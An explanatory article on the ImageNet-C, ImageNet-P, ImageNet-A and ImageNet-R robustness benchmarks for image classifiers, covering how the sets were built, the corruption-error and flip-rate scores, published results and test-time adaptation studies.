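# ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as standards of robustness in computer vision

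## ImageNet classifiers, distribution shift and the people who built these tests

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are three sets of test images that researchers use to measure how much accuracy an image classifier loses when the images it labels differ from those it was trained on. ImageNet-C consists of photographs to which a program has added noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a standard classifier got wrong, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other depictions of familiar objects. The sets appeared between 2018 and 2020, and Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, was first author of the paper that introduced each one.

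### ImageNet and its score

Jia Deng and colleagues introduced ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, in 2009. The version that became the standard benchmark, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes, many of them animals and household objects. Researchers train a model on the training set, then test it on the validation set, whose images it has not seen. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ImageNet-R, reports that the larger ImageNet-21K has about 14 million labelled images, roughly ten times as many as ImageNet-1K, so ImageNet-1K has something over a million.

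ImageNet is narrower than its size suggests. Its annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. The test images also tend to be simple close-ups, as Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the ImageNet-A paper, citing earlier work by Benjamin Recht and colleagues.

An ImageNet classifier takes the pixel values of one image and returns 1,000 probabilities, one per class, which add up to one. It predicts the class with the highest probability. Basart (2021) points out in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation with chapters on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, that the model has to pick one of its labels whatever the picture shows, unless the designers add a catch-all class.

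Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a classifier's first guess is right, and top-1 error is the remainder. AlexNet, the 2012 network that serves as the baseline for ImageNet-C, has a top-1 error of 43.5% on the ordinary validation images. ResNet-50, a 2015 design that became a standard choice, has 23.9%. Both figures come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the main ImageNet-C paper.

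The score is crude in one respect, because it counts mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier as heavily as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Partly for this reason, ImageNet-A includes only 200 of the 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion among them would be egregious. ImageNet-R also covers 200 classes.

### When test images stop resembling training images

A good validation score is evidence about future performance only if training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, an assumption Basart states in its usual form. The distribution here is the process that produced the pictures, including the websites they came from, the cameras, and the instructions to the annotators. ImageNet's validation images come from the same process as its training images, but the pictures a deployed system receives usually do not. Such a mismatch between training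 and test images is called distribution shift. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a study of classifiers for diabetic eye disease that were tuned in the laboratory and performed worse when health workers in Thailand used them in the field.

Researchers can test a classifier's robustness to distribution shift by creating a shift or finding one. To create a synthetic shift, they run an algorithm over existing images, for instance to add noise or fog. Each altered image keeps its original label, and researchers can adjust the severity of the damage. Because they can also compare each altered image with the clean original, they can attribute any drop in accuracy to the damage. However, simulated fog may not closely resemble real fog.

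A natural shift comes from unmodified images that were collected in a different way or from different sources. These images are real, but researchers lose most of their control over what changes. The ImageNet-R paper notes that time, camera and location often change together and in unknown ways, which makes a drop in accuracy hard to explain. ImageNet-C tests a synthetic shift, and ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R test natural ones.

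In this literature, "natural" means only that no algorithm altered the image. A picture of an embroidered dog counts, and so does every photograph in ImageNet-A, even though the selection was artificial and included only photographs that particular classifiers had failed on. The distinction between natural and synthetic shifts matters because a method could improve robustness to one and not the other. By 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues had presented results suggesting that methods which help with synthetic shifts do little for natural ones. If that were true in general, ImageNet-C would lose most of its practical interest.

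### Average case and worst case

In machine learning papers around 2018 the word "robustness" usually referred to something else, namely resistance to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly, and on purpose, so that the classifier's answer changes while a person would still give the old one. Hendrycks and Dietterich complained that the popularity of this topic had made "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeable. They separated the two with a pair of formulas, which start from ordinary accuracy:

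$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

This is the probability that the classifier *f* gives the right label *y* to an image *x*, when image and label come from the distribution *D*. Corruption robustness puts a corruption *c* between the image and the classifier, and averages over a set *C* of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

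Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here δ is a pattern that an attacker adds to the pixels, and *b* is a small limit on its size. Researchers commonly let each colour value change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Basart explains that they settled on this limit because larger changes could alter what a human would call the image.

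Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images under each of nine of ten corruptions and on none under the tenth. Its average accuracy is 81% if the corruptions are weighted equally, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Someone choosing a camera system for ordinary weather may care about the average, while someone expecting an attacker will care about the worst case.

In the average-case formula, the weights are supposed to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Nobody had measured that, so the authors used their own list of "common" corruptions instead, and a different list would give a different score. In the worst-case formula, the minimum is printed outside the probability, which literally means that a single pattern δ has to work against all images at once. In practice, attackers tailor the pattern to each image, and the training objective in the ImageNet-A paper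 reflects this by placing the attacker's choice inside the average over images.

The argument for the worst-case definition is that a guarantee would cover all damage within the budget, including kinds nobody thought to list. One objection around 2018 was that such guarantees were rarely achieved, and new attacks often quickly defeated new defences. Another was that the definition was unrealistic. Basart calls the standard scenario, in which the attacker can inject noise directly into the system, largely unrealistic as a security threat. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat an argument by Justin Gilmer and others that a real attacker can often submit any image and has no reason to stay within a tiny budget. The other approach also had a precedent in speech recognition, where researchers had long concentrated on street noise and background chatter because those are always present.

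A model can be robust to worst-case perturbations without being robust to real-world blur. The ImageNet-R paper tests a ResNet-50 trained against such perturbations. On a small collection of real blurry photographs, its error was 71.6%, compared with 58.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training had also made the model worse at classifying clean images, raising its error from 7.9% to 25.1% on a 200-class version of the test. Still, the training clearly did not protect the model against blur.

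### What researchers knew by 2018

By then people in the field freely called ImageNet classifiers "superhuman". A later version of *Natural Adversarial Examples* traces the claim to a 2015 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues. Accuracy had levelled off, and the last ImageNet competition took place in 2017.

Hendrycks and Dietterich review several studies from 2016 and 2017 that had already given good evidence that the label was misleading. Hossein Hosseini and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision API, a commercial image-recognition service, fail by adding impulse noise, which scatters stray coloured pixels over a picture. Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam tested people and networks on images with blur or Gaussian noise (fine random grain). People did better, even after the networks had extra training on the same noise or blur. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made a similar comparison with noisy and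 elastically warped images. They found that training on one corruption did not help networks handle others, and that people and networks made different kinds of mistakes.

That failure to generalize was probably the finding that most influenced later work. Igor Vasiljevic and colleagues had seen it even among types of blur. A network trained on one type did not learn to cope with others, and training on several could slightly lower performance. A good score on a corruption used in training is therefore little evidence of how a model will handle new ones. This is why Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a large and varied set of corruptions and discouraged researchers from training on them.

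The field lacked a common test. Each group chose its own distortions and strengths, which left room for what ImageNet-C's two authors called moving goal posts and cherry-picking. ImageNet-C was an attempt to set the same distortions and strengths for everyone.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the original version of the ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that AlexNet mislabelled 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over five strengths. ResNet-50's error was 80% of AlexNet's, or about 71%, roughly three times its error on clean images. They concluded that "our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman". They gave no human score on ImageNet-C, so the comparison with people rests on the earlier studies and on the common observation that a bit of snow or blur does not stop anyone from recognising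 a dog. The comparison seems safe for mild damage but less so for some of the strongest settings, since Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as running from "negligible to pulverizing".

### Who built the sets

Hendrycks wrote the ImageNet-C paper with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University. They posted the first version in July 2018 and a revised one in 2019. ImageNet-C hardly changed between the two, and the scores of the seven networks in the main results table are identical. The 2018 version paired it with Icons-50, a set of 10,000 icons in 50 classes from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. When Hendrycks and Dietterich withheld all Microsoft-style icons from training, a small ResNet recognised only 58.3% of them. It reached 97.2% when they instead withheld single versions of icons whose other versions it had seen. The 2019 version replaced Icons-50 with ImageNet-P,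 which tests whether predictions stay stable under very small changes to an image. Two years later, ImageNet-R again tested classifiers on unfamiliar styles.

ImageNet-A followed in July 2019. Hendrycks's co-authors were Kevin Zhao of the University of Washington, Steven Basart of the University of Chicago, and Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song of Berkeley. The acknowledgements credit Ludwig Schmidt with the initial suggestion to collect naturally occurring instances of the common corruptions. Schmidt also worked on ImageNetV2, a new test set meant to reproduce the original, and on the paper by Taori and colleagues that cast doubt on synthetic tests.

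The first version of the ImageNet-R paper, from June 2020, has thirteen authors. Nine were at Berkeley, Basart was at Chicago, and Frank Wang, Evan Dorundo and Justin Gilmer were at Google. Google was therefore involved in one of these tests from its first publication, before company papers routinely used the sets. Google's contribution is clearest in a companion set of shopfronts cut from Street View images, which the authors could not release to the public.

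People often describe the three sets as student work, which is at least partly right. The title pages list institutions but not positions, so they do not show who was a student. Basart certainly was, since he submitted his dissertation at Chicago in December 2021. According to a later version of the ImageNet-A paper, graduate students checked that set's photographs by hand over several months. For ImageNet-R, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk filtered the images first, and graduate students then went through those that remained.

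The 2019 ImageNet-C paper acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, including AI. The ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R papers acknowledge a Frontier grant from the National Science Foundation, the American government's general funder of basic science.

### Why the authors called it safety work

All three papers briefly connect robustness with safety. Hendrycks and Dietterich call robustness essential for systems in "safety-critical applications" and offer ImageNet-C as a way to see which classifiers are preferable for such applications. The ImageNet-A paper refers to vision systems in "increasingly precarious environments". The ImageNet-R paper ends by arguing that developers will need several different tests to make models that are "both robust and safe".

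Basart, who explains the reasoning at more length, defines robustness as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions" and names self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis as areas where a lack of it could hurt people. A car that recognises pedestrians only in clear weather is dangerous, and testing it on clear-weather photographs will not reveal the danger. Safety in this sense means reliability, and the argument does not depend on a system having goals of its own or on anyone misusing it.

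Safety is hard to dispute as a reason to care about robustness, but an ImageNet-C score is incomplete as a measure of safety. The three papers present the link between scores on altered or unusual ImageNet pictures and fewer accidents as plausible, but they include no tests of driving systems or diagnostic tools. From the start, Hendrycks and Dietterich also offered the ImageNet-C score as a sign of general progress in computer vision. After finding that some newer networks improved much more on ImageNet-C than on clean images, they suggested that corruption robustness might be a better measure than ordinary accuracy of progress in representation learning, meaning how well networks extract useful features from images.

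## Corruption robustness: ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich defined two scores for ImageNet-C that rank some well-known networks differently. ResNet-50 does much better than AlexNet on one score and slightly worse on the other. Whether classifiers had become more robust by 2018 therefore depends partly on which score is used.

### Fifteen kinds of damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption, each with five levels of severity, and ran every image through all of them. This produced 75 corrupted copies of each image, or 3.75 million test images in total. The 15 types are sorted into four groups, and each group has one extra type that does not count toward the score.

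| Group | Types in the test | Spare type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruption types imitate something that happens to real cameras or files. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves quickly toward an object. Brightness is in the weather group because it varies with daylight. Where they could, the authors varied the corruptions randomly, so that each image gets its own fog cloud. They also saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so a picture with Gaussian noise has slight compression damage too.

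The spare corruption types are for tuning, because choosing a training method's settings by their ImageNet-C results would inflate the final score. Hendrycks and Dietterich cared about new kinds of damage because people handle them easily, as when they see a photograph with an unfamiliar Instagram filter. In the 2018 version of their paper, they ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discouraged it and asked researchers to state clearly whether they had done it. They allowed any other training images, ordinary cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise.

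This leaves a large grey area, since uniform noise looks much like Gaussian noise. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, measured how much training on one distortion helps with similar ones. They trained copies of ResNet-18, a small network, to sort ImageNet pictures into five broad classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish), adding a different distortion to each copy's training images. Their robustness score is accuracy on distorted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. A normally trained network scored 0.81 under Gaussian noise, while the one trained on speckle noise scored 0.97. Training on any one of four blurs also gave a score of at least 0.89 on the other three, compared with 0.61 to 0.80 for the normally trained network.

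These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding by Vasiljevic and colleagues that training on one type of blur did not help with others. The easier task may explain part of the difference, because telling a bird from a dog takes less fine detail than telling apart 1,000 classes. But if training on one corruption helps even somewhat with similar ones on the full task, a researcher who tunes on speckle noise and Gaussian blur gets considerable help with the seven noise and blur types in the test, without breaking any rule. The rule also assumes that researchers know what is in their training data. That became doubtful once they trained on images from the web, and the doubt later led to a new set of corruptions called LAION-C.

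Laugros and colleagues instead took the overlap to mean that ImageNet-C has too many noises and blurs. They also complained that it leaves out occlusion (something blocking part of the object), translation and rotation. I think the complaint about balance is fair, since noise and blur make up seven of the fifteen types and all types count equally.

### From error rates to a single score

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet gets 56.5% of images wrong when only the brightness changes and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise, averaged over the five severities. To put the types on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the top-1 error of classifier *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

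$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A classifier can get a good mCE simply by being good at ImageNet. To isolate the harm that the corruption does, the authors subtract the clean error first:

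$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

The example below shows how the two scores can diverge. It uses the real clean errors of AlexNet and ResNet-50, but the corruption errors are made up.

| | Clean error | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of the five | Sum of the rises above clean |
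|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 | 177.5 |
| New model | 23.9 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 325 | 205.5 |

The new model's corruption error is 325/395, or about 82, which is better than AlexNet's. Its relative corruption error is 205.5/177.5, or about 116, which is worse. The new model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every severity, but its error rises more because it starts much lower on clean images and both models are nearly always wrong at severity 5.

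Relative mCE is not enough to measure robustness on its own. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is zero, far better than that of any useful network.

Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet as the baseline for the mCE but wrote that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average of error rates. Any baseline yields a usable score, but it also determines how much each corruption counts, so a different baseline could reverse the order of two classifiers with close scores. With AlexNet in the denominator, one extra percentage point of error on brightness raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one extra point on impulse noise. In the relative mCE the ratio is nearly four to one, because AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points under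 brightness changes and by almost 49 under impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG compression, largely because AlexNet handles JPEG compression well.

An mCE is also easy to misread as an error rate. ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7, but its average error on the corrupted images is about 61%.

### What the 2019 results showed

The networks in this table were trained only on clean ImageNet images. The figures come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and lower is better in every column.

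| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, while the relative mCE rose slightly. The authors concluded that the improvements were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements" and that corruption robustness itself had barely changed. The conclusion also holds in plain percentage points, since corrupting the images raises AlexNet's average error by about 35 points and ResNet-50's by about 37.

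The claim that years of work on network design had barely improved robustness depends on measuring robustness as the difference between clean and corrupted accuracy. Laugros and colleagues instead divide corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy. By that measure, AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy on the corrupted images and ResNet-50 keeps about half, which makes ResNet-50 considerably more robust. Neither calculation is wrong, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the difference to the ratio, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. Even so, ResNet-50 misclassified most of the corrupted images.

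The DenseNet and ResNeXt rows are harder to explain by accuracy. Both designs make more use of combining outputs from many layers or parallel branches, which Hendrycks and Dietterich call feature aggregation. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but does better on corrupted ones, on both scores. Size also helped, with DenseNet-161 beating DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-101 beating ResNeXt-50 on both scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich predicted that even deeper and wider networks might be more robust.

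This early finding about scale was narrow. It covered larger networks trained on the same images, not larger training sets, and rested on a few pairs of networks. CondenseNets, which designers prune to run on small devices, provided a test in the opposite direction. One with a clean error of 26.3% had an mCE of 80.8, much worse than the similarly accurate DenseNet-121, and pruning it further raised the mCE to 84.6.

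Techniques aimed at robustness gave smaller gains than a bigger network did. Evening out the contrast of each image before classification lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. Training it on both ordinary photographs and copies repainted in artistic styles, a method by Geirhos and colleagues, gave an mCE of 69.3. Removing noise from the images beforehand raised the mCE to 82.1, probably because the denoiser also smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-101 gave an mCE of 62.2.

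### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, tests stability under very small changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences of more than 30 frames from each validation image, using ten kinds of perturbation: two noises, two blurs, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. In a translation sequence, the picture moves sideways by one pixel per frame. ImageNet-P covers two of the changes that Laugros and colleagues found missing from ImageNet-C, though only in tiny steps.

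The score counts how often the top prediction changes between one frame and the next. For *m* sequences of *n* frames, the flip probability for perturbation *p* is

$$\mathrm{FP}_p=\frac{K_p}{m(n-1)}$$

where $K_p$ is the number of neighbouring pairs of frames on which the two predictions differ, and $m(n-1)$ is the number of all such pairs. Noise works slightly differently. Each noisy frame is a fresh alteration of the clean image, so the authors compare every frame with the clean one instead of with its neighbour. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate, or mFR.

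Predictions were unstable even under these small changes. When an image slowly changed size, ResNet-18's prediction changed between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. Larger networks also did better here, with an mFR of 43.2 for ResNeXt-101 compared with 58.0 for ResNet-50.

Stability is a separate property from corruption robustness. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better mFR (66.9 against 72.8). Networks that process an image at several scales at once improved the mCE by about three points but did not noticeably improve stability. Adversarial logit pairing cut a ResNet-50's average flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of the test, even though other researchers had already broken it as a defence against adversarial examples.

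The flip rate does not take the correct label into account, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would never flip and would score a perfect zero. The mFR is therefore informative only alongside an accuracy figure.

### Image size

In the 2018 version, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that results on corrupted 32×32 images do not predict robustness on larger images. They still released CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to a popular dataset of 32×32 images, along with versions in several other sizes. CIFAR-10-C takes little compute to run, and researchers continue to use it, but the 2018 remark is a reason not to treat it as a small ImageNet-C.

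Image size plausibly matters because much of the damage occurs at a particular scale. A speck of noise one pixel wide covers a thirty-second of the width of a tiny picture but less than half a percent of the width of a standard one. Resizing also alters the damage, since shrinking a noisy image averages neighbouring pixels and removes some of the noise. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, shrink ordinary ImageNet pictures to 256×256 pixels and keep the central 224×224, whereas ImageNet-C images come already cropped. To test a network built for larger inputs, researchers have to enlarge the damaged images or use another edition of the set. Small differences in results between papers that use different input sizes probably mean little.

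### May a classifier adapt to the damage?

Schneider and colleagues also raised a larger objection, that ImageNet-C scores underestimate the robustness of classifiers that can use unlabelled images to adjust to a corruption. Under the standard protocol, a classifier labels each image on its own, even if it has just seen thousands of others with the same corruption. Many real systems see the same conditions repeatedly. A hospital scanner produces the same kind of image every day, dirt stays on a factory camera, and a car in a sandstorm takes many pictures through the same sand.

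Their adjustment is simple. Most image networks of the time contained batch normalisation layers. At each such layer the network has computed a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. The layer subtracts a mean from these numbers and divides by a standard deviation, which keeps them in the range that the later layers learned to handle. Ordinarily the mean and the standard deviation come from the training images. Noise or fog shifts the numbers, the stored values no longer fit, and every later layer receives distorted input. Schneider and colleagues replaced the stored values with a blend:

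$$\bar{\mu}=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar{\sigma}^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+N}$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the mean and variance from training, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of *n* corrupted test images, and *w* is the weight given to the test images. *N* is a chosen constant, and a larger *N* gives the training values more weight. The method needs no labels and does not change the learned weights.

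Adapting ResNet-50 on batches of eight images lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 65.0. Using all 50,000 images of a given corruption type and severity lowered it to 62.2, the same score as the much larger ResNeXt-101 without adaptation. Around 32 images were enough for nearly all of the gain. All 25 networks tested from a standard software library improved, often by about ten points.

Adaptation also changed the order of the leading methods. Assemble Net, a ResNet-50 variant that combines many training techniques, went from 52.3 to 50.1. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, a data augmentation method from the ImageNet-R paper, went from 60.4 to 49.4, overtaking Assemble Net. The better choice between the two therefore depends on whether the deployed system can adapt.

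Adapting to the test images arguably defeats the purpose of the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how a classifier handles new corruptions, and fog is no longer new after 50,000 foggy images. The test images are also sorted by corruption type. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the types and severities together, the benefit almost disappeared, with a top-1 error of 60.9% after adaptation and 61.1% before. Most of the gain therefore depends on neighbouring images sharing the same corruption, though adapting to a single image still lowered the mCE to 71.4. Schneider and colleagues asked for adapted scores to be reported alongside the ordinary ones, which seems right because the two scores describe different situations, such as using a scanner and using a phone camera.

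The experiment also helps explain why networks fail on ImageNet-C. Correcting two statistics per feature map recovers so much accuracy that the network must still be detecting useful features in the damaged image. The same correction did not help on ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50's error stayed above 99%. On ImageNet-R it reduced the error modestly, from 63.8% to 59.9%.

Later methods also update some of the learned parameters during testing. A common approach, introduced in the Tent method, adjusts the normalisation layers to make the network's predictions more confident. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) distinguishes the "mild" setting, where each batch contains one type of corruption, from "wild" settings with mixed corruptions, single images or a changing balance of classes.

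Mixed corruptions are still a problem, but a smaller one than in 2020. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*, cite a strong existing method whose accuracy drops from 71.3% to 65.9% when the corruptions are mixed. They blame the use of one set of adjustments for every kind of corruption. Their method keeps several sets of normalisation parameters and learns to pick one for each image. On mixed corruptions at the highest severity, it raised the accuracy of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, from 55.5% to 67.2%. But without the term that spreads images across the different sets, accuracy fell to 26.3%, less than half the network's accuracy without adaptation.

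Such failures are common when a network keeps training on its own predictions. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let one method update the model continuously without resetting it. Accuracy dropped below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because early mistakes fed into later updates. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls standard adaptation benchmarks unsuitable for judging long-term stability and uses longer streams built from ImageNet-C, including one that repeats four especially hard corruptions 20 times.

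On CIFAR-10-C, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) identifies a small group of low-severity corruptions on which every adaptation method tested did worse than no adaptation. It found no collapse over the length of stream it covered, so collapse is a risk of some set-ups rather than a certainty. A survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), cautions against treating scores on corruption benchmarks as evidence of a general ability to adapt, partly because the set of classes is fixed in these tests but may change in deployment.

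Pretraining on very large datasets does not always remove the need for adaptation. Schneider and colleagues suggested that it might, after testing ResNeXt-101 networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Adaptation barely changed one network's mCE, from 51.7 to 51.6, and worsened a larger network's, from 45.7 to 47.3. Huang and colleagues later tried more than 20 adaptation methods on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a vast collection of captioned web images. Without adaptation, CLIP classified 66.7% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly but only 25.5% of ImageNet-C images. The best method raised the ImageNet-C figure to 35.0%, recovering about a quarter of the lost accuracy. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because CLIP had no further training on ImageNet and the successful methods update parameters instead of just recomputing statistics.

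## Natural adversarial examples: ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues selected the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A by running ResNet-50 classifiers on a large pool of candidates and keeping only pictures that the classifiers got wrong, a method they call adversarial filtration. A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence.

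Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs right in the 200 classes that ImageNet-A covers, but a ResNet-50 gets only about 2% of ImageNet-A photographs right. The main dispute about the set is how much of that drop reflects a general weakness of image classifiers and how much comes from selecting pictures that one network misclassified.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

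Hendrycks and colleagues first narrowed down the classes. They tried to leave out closely related breeds, rare classes, classes whose appearance had changed since 2012 (such as iPod), vague classes (spiral), common backdrops (valley) and classes that appear together in pictures (bee and honeycomb).

They then downloaded photographs from several sites, including iNaturalist (where users post and label pictures of wildlife), the photo-sharing site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They used the users' labels and tags as provisional class labels. ImageNet's test set was too small, since filtering would have left some classes with no images.

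The filter had five steps:

1. Two ResNet-50 classifiers looked at ten crops of each photograph. Both had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One then had further training on the 200 chosen classes, while the researchers simply ignored the other's remaining 800 outputs.
2. If either network classified any crop correctly, the photograph was out.
3. If either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, the photograph was also out.
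4. Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were very common. The researchers therefore kept at most 15 examples of each confusion.
5. Graduate students picked the final images by hand, looking for clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, and allowing at most 15 photographs per confusion left 1,452, which must cover at least 97 different wrong answers. The students chose 80 of these photographs, and the researchers believed they could have found hundreds more with more time.

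ImageNet-A shows that classifiers can fail on clear photographs, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. In the dragonfly example, the filter removed the 89% of downloaded photographs on which the networks had at least some success. A ResNet-50's score of 2% on ImageNet-A therefore does not mean that it fails on 98% of the dragonfly pictures people post online.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90% of ImageNet-A images correctly. These students had memorised the classes to build the set, so the estimate applies to well-prepared people.

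After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, the researchers also described some typical mistakes. Networks applied some classes too broadly, for example by labelling tricycles as bicycles or digital clocks as keyboards. They relied heavily on colour and texture. They also associated objects with their usual surroundings, so a hummingbird feeder could lead them to predict a hummingbird, and snow a shovel. Across frames of the same swimming alligator, the prediction changed between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The researchers noticed these mistakes while browsing and did not count them, so the examples do not show how much each kind contributes to the low scores.

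### The first scores

The table gives some of the accuracies that Hendrycks and colleagues reported. Random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks | 22.4% |
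| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

The ResNet-50 in the first row scores above zero because it is a new network that the researchers trained from scratch, not one of the two used in the filter. Architectures that had no part in the selection also scored low, with DenseNet-121 at 2.16% and VGG-19 at 2.11%.

AugMix and CutMix are forms of data augmentation, which alters training images to make a network less sensitive to irrelevant changes. AugMix blends several altered versions of a picture, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another. None of the augmentation methods added much more than five points to accuracy on ImageNet-A. Training on photographs repainted in artistic styles had clearly improved ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C but added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for worst-case pixel changes, lowered accuracy to 1.68%.

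More labelled data gave mixed results. Pretraining on Places365, a large collection of labelled scenes, left accuracy at 1.56%, while pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21K added about nine percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A itself, but it still scored below 2% on the other 20%. This suggests that the photographs do not share one simple pattern that a network can quickly learn, although 6,000 images is a small training set.

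Changing the architecture produced the largest gains. Replacing the standard blocks of ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks, which process features at several scales, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from about 6% to 22.4%. The larger version of DeiT, a vision transformer without a ResNet's convolutions, did better still. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising path to robustness.

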